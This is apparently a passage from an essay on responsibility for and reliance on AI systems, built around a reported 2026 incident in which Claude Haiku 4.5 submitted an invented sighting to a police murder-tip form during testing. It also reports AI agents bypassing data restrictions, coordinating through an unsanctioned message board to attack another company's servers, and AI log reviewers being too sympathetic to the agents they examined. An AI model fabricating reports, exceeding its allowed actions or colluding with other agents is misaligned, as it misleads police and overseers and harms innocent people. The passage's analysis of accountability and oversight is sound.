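We can test these answers on an incident from 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The message said the sender remembered seeing someone matching the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page had not described any suspect. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

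The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A sensible employee would not have needed that rule, because she would have seen that the page concerned a real death and that a made-up sighting could waste detectives' time or put suspicion on an innocent person. Like Baier's babysitter with the purple paint, the model did something its instructions had not forbidden but that nobody who understood their purpose would have done.

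The incident was one of several the company disclosed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw and getting around restrictions on data. The company judged that the cases it had found had little real-world effect. Based on the transcript, it thought the model in the Philadelphia case had been producing example content and had not been trying to deceive anyone, though it said further analysis might change this view.

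Schneier's answer works well here. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote its instructions and ran the test, so the act was easy to tie to people who could answer for it. The police made their demands of the company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The company therefore took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it, 81 in all. The police called the delay unacceptable. Whatever the model's share of responsibility for the tip, the company was responsible for the delay. Anthropic stopped the testing process, added a check to future tests and later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

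It is unclear whether the model met all three of List's conditions. It had control in the sense that it could have left the form unsent. It had some of the relevant knowledge, because the page was about a murder, but it is less clear whether it thought real people would read the form. Moral agency is the hardest condition to assess. The model might well condemn false tips if someone asked about them, but it sent one anyway. Even if it met all three conditions, holding it responsible would achieve little, because it owns nothing and Anthropic would have to carry out any retraining.

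If the model was not trying to deceive anyone, nobody lied to the police, and Anthropic has at most carelessness to answer for. That leaves no responsibility gap, even though a person who knowingly invented the same tip would have lied. A gap would open if further analysis showed that the model had set out to deceive, because no person would have committed the deception and the model may not be fit to answer for it.

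Responsibility would also be harder to assign if one company had trained the model, another had written the instructions and a third had run the test. The trainer might have expected the operator to block the model from submitting forms, while the operator expected the model to have been trained not to submit them. Each would have a partial excuse, and the police might need months to find out which company to complain to. The companies could prevent this by agreeing in advance which of them will answer for the whole system. The government has begun to impose one duty of this kind. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that US officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models and to address those incidents.

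### The agent that stood out

When many agents act together, people tend to look for a ringleader. Grinbaum (2026) argues in *The Hermon Moment* that this can lead them to blame the wrong party. The essay discusses an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately during security tests but began to use a shared message board. Many of them took part in an attack on the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The essay takes its facts from an investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

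One agent stood out because it handed out many tasks, but it was not the main coordinator of the attack. Other agents also passed on tasks and coordinated work, and the group's conventions outlasted the agents that had started them. Grinbaum compares the prominent agent with Shemihazah, who leads the fallen angels in an ancient Jewish text. Shemihazah fears that the others will back out and leave him to be punished alone, so all two hundred swear an oath on Mount Hermon. Investigators found no such oath among the agents. The agents' organization grew out of small acts such as answering a request or copying another agent's way of marking a task, though people may later describe it as having a founding moment.

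Blaming the whole group is also a problem, because the group had no stable membership, no single decision procedure and no way for anyone to hold it responsible. Grinbaum warns that talk of a "rogue AI collective" can also draw attention away from the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents.

The essay is mainly interpretation, and it leaves open how typical its quoted exchanges are. But its point about leaders also applies to the water service. Residents would naturally blame the program that writes the advice, because they see its words, even though the fault lay in the choice of a weekly average two steps earlier. Developers can check such suspicions by rerunning the task without the suspected agent. If the group still does the same thing, that agent was not essential to the behavior.

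The incident also shows a limit to the value of complete records. The agents exchanged too many messages for anyone to read them all, so the investigators had AI systems do much of the analysis. Some of these systems were too sympathetic to the agents they were examining. When software has to read a log, the log helps hold people to account only if someone can check the software's findings.

### Five things to settle before relying on a system

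The resident can decide whether to drink the water without waiting for philosophers and courts to agree. She can work out exactly what she is relying on, for which task and on what evidence, what she would lose if it failed, and how she could recover.

How much reliance on an AI system is reasonable can depend on the task, even when the output is the same. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that writes a small correction to a program. If a developer reads the correction before accepting it, she mainly needs it to be right and to suit the surrounding code, and she will probably notice if it doesn't meet those needs. If the agent installs the same correction without review, a subtle error may go unnoticed until the software fails, so she needs to know how bad a failure would be, how soon anyone would detect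 it and how easily they could undo it.

When the resident in the water case asks what lead does to the body, she relies mostly on the model. If she is frightened and counts on a calm answer, she relies on the persona, which can drift in such conversations. Whether a dangerous reading reaches her depends on the team of instances that handles it. The advice on her screen depends on the whole service, including the sensors. If the developer has promised to announce every update, she relies on it to do so, and because it has made that commitment, she may also be able to trust it. Good evidence about one of these may be of little use in judging another, as an excellent chemistry score does not show that the sensors work.

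| Task | Mainly relies on | Useful evidence | Loss if it fails | Means of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a lead figure | Model | Tests on questions with known answers | A misunderstanding | Asking a doctor or the utility |
| Saying whether today's water is safe | Whole service | Trials since the last update that include dangerous days | Exposure until someone notices | Laboratory tests and a list of everyone who got the advice |
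| Closing the intake in an alarm | Whole service | Simulated alarms, both real and false | Hours without water, or contaminated water in the pipes | A chemist who can overrule it |
| Announcing updates | Developer | Its record of announcing earlier ones | Confidence in a system that no longer exists | A complaint to the regulator or a claim in court |

How much evidence a person needs before relying on a system depends on what she would lose if it were wrong. Suppose bottled water costs the resident $2 a day, and she values the harm from a day of drinking unsafe water at $100. Relying on the service makes sense if the chance that it wrongly calls the water safe is below 2/100, or 2%. Her neighbour mixes a baby's formula with tap water and puts the harm at $5,000, so his limit is 2/5,000, or 0.04%. If the service has given a thousand independent pieces of advice without an error since its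 last update, that would suggest a failure rate below about 0.3%. This is enough for the resident, but her neighbour would need about 7,500 without an error. Both calculations assume that contamination will be no more common than it was when the advice was given.

How quickly an error is found and corrected can matter as much as how often errors occur. If an error in the service went unnoticed for 72 days, as the false tip did, the resident would lose $7,200 at $100 a day. A weekly laboratory test would limit the loss to about $700, even if errors were just as frequent.

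With such a test in place, the resident can reasonably drink the water on the service's advice. She could also reasonably let the service issue warnings on its own, since after a false alarm she would only have to buy a few bottles of water. The chemist should still have to approve cancelling a warning, because a mistake would lead people to stop taking precautions while the water is unsafe. These conclusions hold whether or not the service has commitments.

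### Safe because it is weak

Experts can also rely on an AI system without trusting it. In October 2026 METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report, which had concluded that, as of July, there was little risk that the company's models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because it judged that the models were not capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and it doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

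This is like leaving a stranger alone with a locked safe because he doesn't know how to open it. Your confidence may be entirely justified even if you have no opinion of his character, but only until he learns to open safes. If you trusted him for his honesty, you would have less reason to worry about what he learned.

Reliance on a model's weakness is likewise reasonable only while the weakness lasts, and each more capable model removes some of the grounds for it. Evidence of weakness goes out of date because systems improve, whereas most other evidence about a system goes out of date because the system may have become worse. Anyone who relies on METR's conclusion should note its date and ask for evidence about safeguards and training before applying it to a later model.

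### Handing over a task or an authority

As AI systems become more capable, people will have to settle which decisions to hand over to them. List thinks rules should specify, for example, whether a medical system may prescribe medicines, whether a business system may enter valid contracts, and whether a military system may make certain decisions on its own in a crisis.

Schneier expects people to have little choice about depending on the decisions of AI systems, just as they have to depend on the local police because no other force serves the town. He adds that people who think of an AI system as a friend will tend to forget how powerful the company behind it is.

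There is still a case for giving some systems the final say. If a system made better medical decisions than any doctor, a rule that a doctor must always be able to overrule it would cause avoidable deaths, as would a ban on the more accurate diagnostic program. But this argument is about competence, and many public decisions also require people to choose between aims. Even a system that predicted every consequence perfectly could not work out from its predictions how much weight the council should give to new pipes and how much to a park.

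Giving a system a task is different from giving it authority, no matter how serious its decisions are. A system has authority when it sets aims or rules that other people have to follow. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions faster than any passenger could overrule them, but it has only a task, because the passenger chooses the destination, legislators write the traffic rules and a regulator can take the car off the road.

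But a task can turn into an authority without anyone deciding that it should. If the chemist approves everything the water service recommends for five years without looking at the readings, the service is making the decisions, even though she still signs the form. By then the utility may have nobody left who could do the work without it. To prevent this, the utility has to make sure that its chemists sometimes disagree with the service and can run the waterworks when it is switched off.

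On these terms, the service can have the power to close the intake within seconds of an alarm, because the chemist can open it again. It should not have the power to set the legal limit for lead, which means deciding how much residents should pay to reduce a risk to their children. Residents can vote against politicians who set a limit they dislike, but they could not vote out the service.
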